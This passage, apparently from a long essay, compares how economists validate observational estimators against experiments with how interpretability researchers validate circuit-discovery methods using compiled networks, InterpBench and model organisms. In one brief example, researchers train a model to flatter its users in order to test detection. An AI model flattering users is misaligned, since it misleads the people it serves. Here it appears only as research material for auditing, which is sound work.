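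When there is no cut-off, a researcher can look for a whole group that already resembles the treated one, preferably nearby. One study of welfare-to-work programmes compared the control group at one office with the control group at another office in the same city. Neither group had received the programme, so the correct estimate was zero. In Oklahoma City, Detroit and Riverside, the two groups had similar earnings for two years before the experiment and five years after it. They reliably differed only in Portland, the smallest site. When the second group came from another city or state, the bias was obvious, and ten kinds of statistical adjustment failed to remove it.

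The remaining successes came from studies that had data on what determined who got the treatment. PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, chose households by a score based on their material circumstances, and a national survey had recorded the same information. In the survey, 58% of poor children aged 13 to 16 were still in school, compared with 48% in the experiment's control group. Adjusting for the variables used in the score lowered the survey figure to 48%. Adjusting only for what most surveys contain, such as age, sex and the schooling of the head of the household, removed little of the bias.

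The two outright failures had none of these advantages. One used a Tennessee experiment with smaller classes, and researchers matched pupils to others across the state without earlier test scores. The experiment showed a gain of 12.7 percentile points, while the matched comparison showed 17.8. In the other, which studied a programme to stop pupils dropping out of school, researchers planned 128 matched comparisons with pupils from other states or from a national survey, but could make the groups similar in only 29. LaLonde's comparison groups had a similar weakness, since they came from national surveys and he knew little about why people had enrolled.

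Cook, Shadish and Wong regarded both failures as weak observational studies. They may have been right, but they already knew the results when they made that judgement, and Shadish had co-written a study that produced one of the eight successes. No more than three comparisons supported any one condition. The review therefore produced plausible hypotheses about when observational estimates work, but other researchers still had to test them.

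### Three arms and four

According to Keller (2019), in *Preliminary Results from a Six-Arm within-Study Comparison*, nearly all within-study comparisons before 2008 had three arms: the experiment's treatment group, its control group, and a non-random group that replaces the control group, as in LaLonde's study. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, pointed out that this design is flawed because the replacement group usually differs from the control group in more than how its members were selected. Its members may live elsewhere, answer a different questionnaire in a different year, or drop out of the study at a different rate.

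In a three-arm design, the gap between the control group and its replacement, which is the bias of a plain comparison, has two parts:

bias = difference due to who takes the treatment + difference due to place, time and measurement.

Methods such as propensity score matching are meant to remove only the part of the gap between observational and experimental estimates that is due to who takes the treatment. An estimate may still miss the experimental benchmark because of the questionnaire, or may match it because the errors from selection and the questionnaire cancel. A single three-arm study can't separate these two sources of error.

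Shadish and colleagues randomly assigned 445 psychology students either to an experiment or to a group that chose its own training. The 235 students in the experiment were randomly assigned to a short training session in mathematics or vocabulary. The other 210 chose between the two sessions, and 62% of them chose vocabulary. Both groups used the same rooms and trainers and took the same tests before and after. Because assignment to the two groups was random, any difference between the two estimates of the training's effect, beyond sampling error, had to come from letting students choose.

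Students who picked a subject tended to be better at it already, so the estimates from students who chose their own training exaggerated its benefit. The table gives the estimated gain in test points, out of 18 for mathematics and 30 for vocabulary.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment | 4.01 | 8.25 |
| Free choice, no adjustment | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Free choice, regression on the recorded variables | 3.85 | 8.21 |
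| Free choice, bands of similar propensity scores | 3.72 | 8.15 |
| Same, with scores based on sex, age, marital status and race only | 4.84 | 8.77 |

The share of the bias that an adjustment removes is 1 − |adjusted − experimental| / |unadjusted − experimental|. Ordinary regression removed 84% of the bias for mathematics and 94% for vocabulary, and the various propensity score methods removed between 59% and 96%. The choice of variables made more difference than the choice of method. Shadish and colleagues had tested the students' abilities beforehand and asked how much they liked each subject. With only sex, age, marital status and race, the adjustment removed 17% of the bias for mathematics and 30% for vocabulary. A researcher who had recorded only those four characteristics would have had no warning that most of the bias remained, because the groups balanced well on them.

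These percentages are less precise than they look. The mathematics bias was 1.00 point, but the two estimates behind it have standard errors of 0.35 and 0.55, so the bias has a standard error of about 0.65. Shadish and colleagues found only borderline evidence that free choice had produced a different estimate. The fraction of bias removed is hard to estimate when the bias itself may have been close to zero. The propensity score results also changed with seemingly minor decisions about missing data, one of which made the bias larger.

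The four-arm design also sacrifices much realism. The training lasted about 15 minutes, nothing depended on the test, and only five of the 450 students who signed up failed to finish. The statisticians Little, Long and Lin wrote in a published comment that the study seemed "more of a classroom exercise". Another commentator, Jennifer Hill, observed that real programmes run for months or years, with people refusing, quitting and losing touch, and that few funders would pay for a second, non-random study alongside an experiment. The design also requires a treatment that researchers can randomise, but observational methods matter most when they can't.

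Hill described a compromise that starts from an ordinary experiment. Using data from a programme for premature babies, researchers removed the treated children whose mothers were African-American and then deleted the record of ethnicity. The remaining treated children no longer matched the control group, but everybody had taken the same tests under the same conditions. The drawback is that the researchers invented the selection rule, and real parents don't enrol their children that way.

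Another limitation is that the four-arm design estimates the average effect for all participants, while policymakers often want the effect for those who would choose the treatment. Keller's six-arm version addresses this by asking some participants to choose a subject and then randomly assigning them to one regardless of their choice. Among those who chose mathematics, comparing participants assigned to mathematics with those assigned to vocabulary amounts to a small experiment on people who would choose mathematics.

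### Eight designs compared

Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, put the earlier hypotheses to a wider test. They collected 39 within-study comparisons, based on 25 experiments, and noted whether each observational estimate had three features:

- a pretest, which is a measurement of the outcome (or something close to it) from before the treatment;
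- a local comparison group, meaning one drawn entirely from the treated group's own local market (for schools, usually the same district);
- rich covariates, meaning other recorded characteristics from at least four areas, such as demographics, education, income and health.

An estimate can have any combination of these, which makes eight designs. To compare test scores with earnings, Zurovac and colleagues divided each bias by the standard deviation of the outcome:

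standardised bias = (observational estimate − experimental estimate) / standard deviation of the outcome.

They treated a bias within 0.10 standard deviations of zero as negligible. In education, a difference of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The table lists one average bias for each outcome in each study. Its last two columns give the probability, as estimated by two statistical models, that the next bias of this kind would be negligible.

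| Design | Number of biases | Mean | Standard deviation | Negligible (Bayesian model) | Negligible (non-Bayesian model) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three | 17 | −0.34 | 0.55 | 26% | 10% |
| Rich covariates | 8 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 37% | 42% |
| Local group | 19 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 38% | 46% |
| Pretest | 26 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 55% | 63% |
| Local group, rich covariates | 7 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 47% | 21% |
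| Pretest, rich covariates | 10 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 61% | 99% |
| Pretest, local group | 17 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 64% | 96% |
| All three | 17 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 69% | 99% |

The standard deviation of the biases matters as much as their mean. With a pretest alone, the biases average exactly zero, but if they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, only about half fall within 0.10 of zero. A single study's bias is one draw from this distribution, so it can be large even though the mean is zero.

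A pretest is clearly the most useful single feature, and the design with all three features is the best on nearly every measure. The pattern is less regular in the middle of the table, where adding rich covariates to a local group made the raw results worse, though only three studies had that combination.

The two models give different estimates of how safe the best design is. The non-Bayesian model estimates each design separately. The Bayesian model also uses results from similar designs, which helps when a design has few studies, and it allows more for the spread of results within a study, so its estimates are more cautious.

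 The 99% for a pretest with rich covariates deserves particular suspicion, because the ten raw biases behind it ran from −0.10 to 0.49.

The meta-analysis is also open to confounding, because each design draws on a different set of studies. If the studies with all three features addressed easier questions, the meta-analysis would overstate how much the features reduce bias. About 60% of the studies concerned academic achievement, where last year's score predicts this year's very well. Zurovac and colleagues report that a mostly independent group later ran six comparisons that each included all eight designs. The ranking largely held, and the probability of negligible bias with all three features was at least 90% under both models.

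### A failure with excellent data

Online advertising provides a much larger test. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 Facebook experiments with 1,673 measured outcomes. In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group that could see the ad and a control group that was never shown it. Typically, 77% of the test group saw the ad. The experimental estimate of the ad's effect on these users is the difference between the two groups' purchase rates divided by the share of the test group that saw the ad.

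Gordon and colleagues then ignored the control group, as if the advertiser had never run an experiment, and compared test-group users who saw the ad with those who didn't. They had over 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, Facebook activity, up to a month of earlier purchases from the advertiser, and Facebook's prediction of how likely the user was to respond.

They tried two estimators. One compared users within bands of similar propensity scores. The other, double machine learning, trained one model to predict who saw the ad and another to predict who bought, and combined them so that modest errors in either had little effect on the estimate. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which the ad raised the rate of each action among people who saw it.

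| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning differed significantly from the experiment for 75% of the outcomes, and the propensity score method for 89%.

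This failure is surprising because the study seems to have all three features that Zurovac and colleagues recommend. The unexposed users came from the same audience, Facebook measured everyone in the same way, and the data included earlier purchases and thousands of covariates. But the data didn't record how users came to see the ad. Each time someone opens Facebook, an automatic auction picks the ads using constantly changing predictions, and Facebook doesn't keep the details of every auction. People who are often online are also more likely both to see an ad and to buy something. Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem", and *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) likewise attributes the result to missing targeting data, which violates unconfoundedness.

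The three features are therefore better seen as ways to capture the selection process than as a guarantee that observational estimates will match experiments. A pupil's earlier test scores may capture most of what matters about who joins a reading programme, but five thousand facts about a Facebook user evidently did not capture why the auction selected that user at a particular time.

### Rules for a fair comparison

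If a within-study comparison is badly designed, a good estimator may fail it or a bad one may pass. Cook, Shadish and Wong drew up criteria to prevent this.

Observational and experimental estimates must measure the same effect to be comparable. *Replicating Experimental Impact Estimates With Nonexperimental Methods* discusses a case where the effects can easily differ, an experiment on charter schools in which some pupils who lost the lottery enrolled anyway. The usual experimental estimate then applies only to pupils whose enrolment depended on the lottery, while an observational estimate covers everyone who attended. Suppose that of 100 lottery winners, 60 attend only because they won and gain 5 points each, 20 would have attended regardless and gain 1 point each, and 20 stay away. The experimental estimate is 5 points. A perfect observational estimate for the 80 who attend is (60 × 5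 + 20 × 1) / 80 = 4 points, which would wrongly appear to be biased by 1 point. The paper proposes using observational methods to estimate the effect of being offered a place, which the experiment measures directly.

The outcome measure must also be the same for all groups, and they should be measured at the same time and, as far as possible, in the same place. Otherwise the comparison reflects differences in measurement as well as the estimator's performance.

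The people who produce the observational estimate should not know the experimental one, but everyone who works on LaLonde's data now does. Shadish and colleagues partly guarded against this problem in their own study by choosing their propensity score model without looking at the test results.

The experimental benchmark also has to be sound. If the random assignment was faulty, or more people left the study from one group than the other, a gap between the experimental and observational estimates may come from errors in the experiment. In the study of school dropouts, the treatment and control groups already differed at two sites before the programme began.

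The observational study should also be done carefully if the purpose is to learn what a method can achieve at its best. A success would then be little evidence that the method works in ordinary practice. LaLonde tested what economists were actually doing, so he needed typical studies, including mediocre ones.

Finally, researchers need to state in advance how close two estimates must be to count as a match. Steiner and Wong (2018), in *Assessing Correspondence Between Experimental and Nonexperimental Estimates in Within-Study Comparisons*, describe choosing this criterion as a common difficulty. Checking whether both studies or neither find a significant effect is unreliable, because two identical experiments that each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

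Another common criterion is that the two estimates are not significantly different. A stricter alternative is equivalence, which requires the data to rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. With a 95% confidence interval for the bias, the estimates are significantly different if the interval excludes zero, and equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Take a margin of 0.10 standard deviations and two invented studies:

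| Study | Estimated bias | Standard error | 95% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.09 to 0.49 | No | No |
| Large | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Yes | Yes |

By the first criterion, the small study succeeds and the large one fails, although the small study's bias is probably much larger. A researcher who relies on "not significantly different" can make almost any estimator pass by collecting too little data. Establishing equivalence requires evidence that the bias is small, which a noisy comparison can't provide. In a three-arm design, both estimates use the same treatment group, whose sampling error largely cancels out of the bias. Treating the estimates as independent therefore overstates the standard error, which makes the interval too wide and a significant difference harder to find.

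The margin has to suit the decision that depends on the estimate. In a hypothetical Facebook campaign, 0.42% of the people who saw an ad bought the product, and 0.40% would have bought it anyway, so the true lift is 5%. If a method estimates a lift of 24%, the advertiser will think the ad raised the purchase rate by about 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.02, and so produced four times as many sales as it did. Yet the standard deviation of a purchase this rare is about 6.3 percentage points, so the bias is roughly 0.01 standard deviations, a tenth of the margin Zurovac and colleagues would allow.

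## What can replace the experiment when studying a neural network?

Researchers cannot use random assignment to find out which parts of a language model perform addition, so they need another source of ground truth to test an interpretability method the way LaLonde tested estimators. They have four main sources, which establish different facts about the network.

| Source of the known answer | What it fixes | The method passes if it | Nearest counterpart in economics |
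| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A program turned into weights | The mechanism | recovers the program's steps and their location | Simulated data |
| An intervention on a real network | The causal effect of changing a component | predicts that effect | A randomised experiment |
| Random weights | The absence of a learned mechanism | finds nothing | A placebo test |
| Deliberate training | A behaviour | detects the behaviour | Real data with an invented selection rule |

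One replacement is a network whose internal mechanism is known in advance. Tracr compiles short programs into network weights, and InterpBench is a collection of networks that researchers trained to follow chosen circuits. Another is to intervene on the network, usually by activation patching, which replaces an internal value during a run and measures how the output changes. A third is to use model organisms, which are language models deliberately trained to have a certain behaviour. AuditBench is a collection of them.

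A benchmark can only check claims about what its designers set. Suppose researchers train a model to flatter its users, and a method then reports that a particular feature represents the intention to flatter. Because they trained the model, the researchers know that it flatters people, but not whether it uses that feature to do so. They can confirm that the method detected the behaviour but not that it explained it.

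### One behaviour, many mechanisms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock (three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock). The networks used 59 numbers instead of a clock's 12. After training, they usually represent the numbers as points on a circle, and they can compute the sum from those points in at least two ways.

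Some networks add angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, or one full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. Other networks take the point inside the circle halfway between the two numbers. For every pair that adds up to 1, this midpoint lies on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. This is called the Pizza algorithm because the lines divide the circle into slices.

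The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. For inputs *a* and *b*, the two algorithms give a candidate answer *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score falls to zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues examined a network with constant attention, which gives each input a fixed weight. When they isolated one of the network's circles at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. A standard network trained on the same task followed the Clock pattern.

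A tester who assumed that every network trained on this task uses the Clock algorithm would therefore mark a correct explanation of a Pizza network as wrong. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both algorithms are versions of one procedure, in which each neuron responds to a limited set of possible answers and the network combines these sets until one answer stands out. The paper compares them to different ways of programming the same standard search algorithm. Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how detailed the description is, so a tester has to choose the level of detail before scoring any explanations.

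Even a tiny network's behaviour can be consistent with tens of thousands of explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of these could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

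They also tried a stricter test, which changes internal values and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, at 159 combinations of algorithm and location. Enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the number. A large language model, which also has many tasks to perform, might therefore have fewer explanations than its size suggests, but nobody can enumerate them to check.

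### Simulated data and real experiments

Economists treat simulated data and real experiments as different kinds of evidence. In a simulation, the economist writes the equations that determine who enrols in a programme and what everyone earns. They then know the true effect exactly and can generate unlimited data, but the simulation includes only the complications they thought of. The men in the Supported Work programme enrolled for reasons nobody had written down, which made LaLonde's comparison a hard test.

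Basing the simulation on real data might combine the advantages of both. *Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński, 2018) examines two ways of doing this. A placebo simulation takes only people who had no training, so the true effect is zero, and labels some of them as trainees, following the pattern of enrolment in the real data. A structured simulation estimates the distribution of each variable from the real data and draws artificial people from those distributions. In both cases, the economist applies several estimators to many simulated datasets and chooses the estimator that does best.

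Advani and colleagues tried this on the Dehejia–Wahba trainees and the CPS comparison group, where the experiment had already shown how well each estimator did. They drew 1,000 samples from these data and ran both kinds of simulation on each. The best of the seven estimators had a bias of $16. Choosing an estimator with the placebo simulations gave an average bias of about $500, and choosing with the structured simulations gave about $600, compared with about $200 for choosing at random.

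The simulations did much better on mean squared error, which counts an estimator's random variation as well as its bias. The estimators selected with them were 16% to 18% worse than the best one, compared with 142% for a random pick. But the estimator selected with the bootstrap, which resamples the real data, was only 8% worse.

The placebo simulation can mislead because the people it labels as trainees received no training. If the real programme helps some people more than others, the simulation leaves out that variation and any bias it would cause. In an artificial example with such variation and two estimators, the placebo simulation picked the better estimator 2.3% of the time and the structured simulation 0.2%, compared with 50% by chance. The job-training results come from one programme, and the simulations' choices were closer to random when Advani and colleagues constructed a version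 of the data in which unconfoundedness was certain to hold. Still, these simulations were tailored to the dataset whose analysis they were meant to guide.

Compiled models resemble simulated data because a researcher writes the mechanism and so decides what difficulties the method will face. Methods may therefore rank differently on trained networks, even if the compiled programs look realistic. An intervention on a trained network is closer to an experiment because it measures a mechanism that nobody designed.

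Model organisms lie between the two. They usually start as ordinary language models, with all the complexity that ordinary training produces, but a researcher chooses which behaviour to add and how to train it in. The study of premature babies similarly combined real children with an invented selection rule.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists also have no known answer to check their methods against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied those methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which engineers understand completely. They used an existing simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors, treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's "behaviours", and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

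| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | They do simple jobs such as addition and are not specific to a game |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the screen | A few transistors that tracked the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
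| Predicting one region's activity from another's past activity (Granger causality) | Registers influence the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | Influence runs in both directions |
| Summarising all activity in six components | Components that matched the clock and the read–write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

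The result from disabling transistors is particularly relevant to interpretability because researchers often switch off parts of a network in the same way. The causal claim was correct, since without one of those transistors, one game failed to start and the other two still worked. But it would be wrong to conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor". A benchmark that checked only causal effects would have passed the method, and you have to know the mechanism to see that the conclusion is wrong.

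Jonas and Kording's test had no set threshold for success. They compared the findings with the account an engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result, and judged that the methods fell well short. Someone else might give the methods more credit for finding the clock. The range of behaviour was also narrow, and they thought that disabling transistors would have revealed more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. But they had complete data and a noiseless system far simpler than a brain, so a lack of data can't explain the failure.

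### Where the parallel fails

Interpretability researchers have one large advantage over economists, which is that they can run a network twice on the same prompt, changing one component the second time, and compare the outputs. This directly measures the effect of the change on that prompt, with no control group and no unrecorded differences between groups. LaLonde needed a lottery only because nobody can observe the same person's 1978 earnings both with and without job training. Researchers can also copy the network, retrain it or scramble its weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that few other sciences have such complete access to what they study.

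Economists, however, usually agree on what they are trying to measure. Everyone in the dispute over LaLonde's results wanted to know how many dollars the programme added to the trainees' earnings. Interpretability claims are often much vaguer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If *h* stands for the activations at some layer and *y* for whether the model refuses, a researcher might be asking any of these questions:

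- Do the activations predict refusal? This compares *p*(*y* | *h*) with *p*(*y*).
- Does changing them change how often the model refuses? This compares *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h*′)) with *p*(*y*), where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to *h*′.
- On a particular prompt where the model complied, what change to the activations would have made it refuse?

None of these answers establishes that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, since another part of the network might also be able to produce refusals. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret about half of them as saying more than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely. But a claim with two possible readings can't have a single benchmark.

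Some researchers think the problem is more basic, because the choice of variables in a causal claim is itself subjective. To test whether a component makes a model truthful, someone must first decide what counts as truthful and what change to the component counts as an intervention. Causal inference takes these definitions as given and can't check them. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made a similar point about whether obesity causes death. He argued that the question has no definite answer until someone specifies how people would lose or gain the weight, since exercise and surgery might have different effects. On this view, a benchmark depends on the judgement of whoever defined its variables, and researchers can do no better than publish their definitions and have people check them against many examples.

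*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a reply. Researchers are free to choose what they want explained, but once they have chosen, how good an explanation is becomes a matter of fact. They must specify a set of questions about the network, the kinds of explanation they will accept, and a measure of error. The error of an explanation *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = E<sub>*q*</sub>[*D*(network's answer to *q*, answer predicted from *e*)],

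where *q* is a question drawn from the chosen set, such as "what would the output be if this activation were zero?", and *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. Two researchers who dislike each other's definitions should still get the same value of *L* for the same explanation, apart from sampling error.

This seems right. Economists also use judgement in choosing what to study, but choosing earnings in 1978 rather than health or happiness did not make the $886 a matter of opinion. Still, the reply has limits. Several explanations may have equally low error, as in the XOR network, and a researcher can choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The paper acknowledges that its framework can't prevent this and recommends only that researchers report their choices. A definition of truthfulness is also much easier to dispute than a figure for annual earnings.

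In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for a more ambitious position. They claim that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how faithfully an explanation fits the network is well defined. If they are right, whether a method finds the correct explanation doesn't depend on which definitions a researcher prefers. But researchers would still need evidence that distinguishes the true explanation from its rivals, and the most direct way to get it is to write the mechanism themselves.

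## What do models built from a known program reveal?

A researcher who writes a program and converts it into a network's weights knows exactly how that network works. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), does this for programs in RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match what a transformer can compute.

The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Each has several attention heads, which each give every position a weighted average of information from other positions. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. RASP has an instruction for each kind of layer. An elementwise instruction changes the value at each position, like a feed-forward layer, while a select-aggregate instruction chooses some positions and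 averages their values, like an attention head.

### From three lines of code to a network

The following program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x", the values are:

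| Position | Token | is_x | Positions selected | frac_prevs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1–2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1–3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1–4 | 1/2 |

Tracr first works out every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. It then builds a block of weights for each instruction from a hand-made library, assigns the blocks to layers, and reserves a separate place in the list of activations for each variable. In this network, the list has 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one holds is_x, and one holds frac_prevs.

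The first feed-forward layer computes is_x by checking which token is present. The second attention layer does the rest with a single head. A head turns scores into averaging weights by the formula

*A*<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>*ij*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*ik*</sub>),

where *s*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the score that position *i* gives to position *j*. Tracr sets the weights so that each selected position scores 100 and no other position scores more than 50. At position 3, the three selected positions therefore get almost exactly a third of the weight each, and the head writes ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 0 = ⅓. The architecture also has an attention layer at the start and a feed-forward layer at the end, which do nothing here.

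If a circuit-discovery method is run on this network, it should return that feed-forward layer, that head and the connection between them.

### Why compiled weights are too tidy

Anyone could find this mechanism by printing the 14 numbers and watching two of them change. Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, so a method could do well just by listing the nonzero ones. Trained networks are much messier and seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by overlapping them, which researchers call superposition, whereas Tracr gives each variable its own dimension or set of dimensions. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating a test on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

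"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" describes an attempt to make networks built from known programs more realistic by training them to use a shorter list of activations. A network built from a program that computes fractions still worked with 6 numbers instead of 14. A compressed network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs differed from the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). The original network had a separate slot for each possible target position, while the compressed one seemed to record the target position as a single number. Training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

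### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers, to combine realistic weights with known circuits. They trained 85 of the networks to each follow a different compiled program, with 59 of the programs taken from an existing collection called TracrBench. The last network follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in the language model GPT-2. The models are semi-synthetic because gradient descent sets the weights but a researcher chooses the circuit.

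The training method relies on interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the network runs on a base input *b* and the replacement value comes from a source input *s*. For example, if the fraction program runs on the base "x a c x" but uses the is_x values from the source "a x x c", which are 0, 1, 1, 0, it outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. A network that follows the program should give the same output when the researcher makes the same replacement in the component assigned to is_x.

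Let *H* be the compiled program, *N* the network in training and Int(*M*, *b*, *s*, *V*) the output of model *M* after the replacement at *V*. Let Π(*V*) be the component of *N* assigned to the program variable *V*, and *y*<sub>*b*</sub> the correct answer for *b*. Training minimises three losses over many pairs of inputs:

- Interchange: Loss[Int(*H*, *b*, *s*, *V*), Int(*N*, *b*, *s*, Π(*V*))]. The program and the network should respond alike to the same replacement.
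- Strictness: Loss[*y*<sub>*b*</sub>, Int(*N*, *b*, *s*, *U*)], where *U* is a component with no assigned variable. Replacing its value should leave the answer correct.
- Behaviour: Loss[*y*<sub>*b*</sub>, *N*(*b*)]. The network should also be right when nobody intervenes.

The first and third losses come from an earlier method, interchange intervention training. That method doesn't intervene on the unassigned components, so they can compute part of the answer even though the assigned ones pass every test. Gupta and colleagues found in practice that many components outside the intended circuit had large effects on the output. The strictness loss largely fixed this. In 15 of their 16 main networks, replacing any one component outside the circuit changed at most 4% of answers, while in the fraction network the figure reached 9%.

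For that program, they also trained an ordinary network, with no constraint on its mechanism, and measured how far the other two networks' weight distributions diverged from its own. The divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the semi-synthetic one. They then ran a circuit-discovery method on all three kinds of network for five programs, removed the components it rejected, and tracked accuracy as they set the method to reject more components. The ordinary networks' accuracy correlated at 0.80 with that of the semi-synthetic networks and at 0.57 with that of the compiled ones.

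The second comparison is more convincing because two networks can have the same distribution of weights but arrange them differently. Both comparisons show only that the networks resemble ordinary ones of the same tiny size. Unlike a language model, which performs many tasks, each of these networks performs only one.

The ground truth also depends on the kind of intervention. Training replaced components' values with values from other inputs. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead, some outside the circuit had large effects. A method that works by zeroing components could report one of these effects correctly and still be penalized for it. When everything outside the fraction network's circuit was replaced with average values, none of the network's outputs were within 0.05 of the right answer, and 84% were within 0.25. This is a harsh test, because it changes many components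 at once and puts the network in a state that never occurred in training.

### How the circuit-discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on their 16 main networks. ACDC works backwards from the output, removing one connection at a time and keeping those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the importance of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients over a series of intermediate steps. The other two methods are versions of subnetwork probing, one that learns which components to switch off and one that learns which connections to switch off.

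The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the methods' scores with ACDC's.

| Method | Chance that ACDC's score is higher | *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
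| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% | 0.03 |

ACDC, EAP-IG and the connection version of subnetwork probing performed too similarly to separate with 16 networks, regardless of the *p*-values. The other two methods clearly did worse. An earlier study compared ACDC and subnetwork probing, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, and found no clear winner.

Circuits identified by hand are a doubtful ground truth for testing interpretability methods. Gupta and colleagues examined the GPT-2 circuit that many such tests use and found that some components outside the circuit affected the output more than some inside it. One feed-forward layer that the original analysis had left out changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

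CircuitLasso, a newer method, recovers circuits without intervening on the network. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) record activations on many inputs and use a penalised regression to predict later components from a few earlier ones. They scored it on the same 16 networks by counting the connections that must be added, removed or reversed to turn the recovered circuit into the true one. It matched EAP and EAP-IG with much less computation. Economists would call this an observational estimator. Its success is less surprising than it would be in a job-training study, because Yin and colleagues could record the components directly and knew from the order of the layers which ones could influence which.

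InterpBench can also test the scores that researchers use when there is no answer key. The usual one is faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the network's output when everything outside it has been replaced. If *p* is the network's distribution over answers and *p*<sub>*C*</sub> the distribution with only circuit *C* intact, a common version is

*F*(*C*) = −E[*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p* ‖ *p*<sub>*C*</sub>)],

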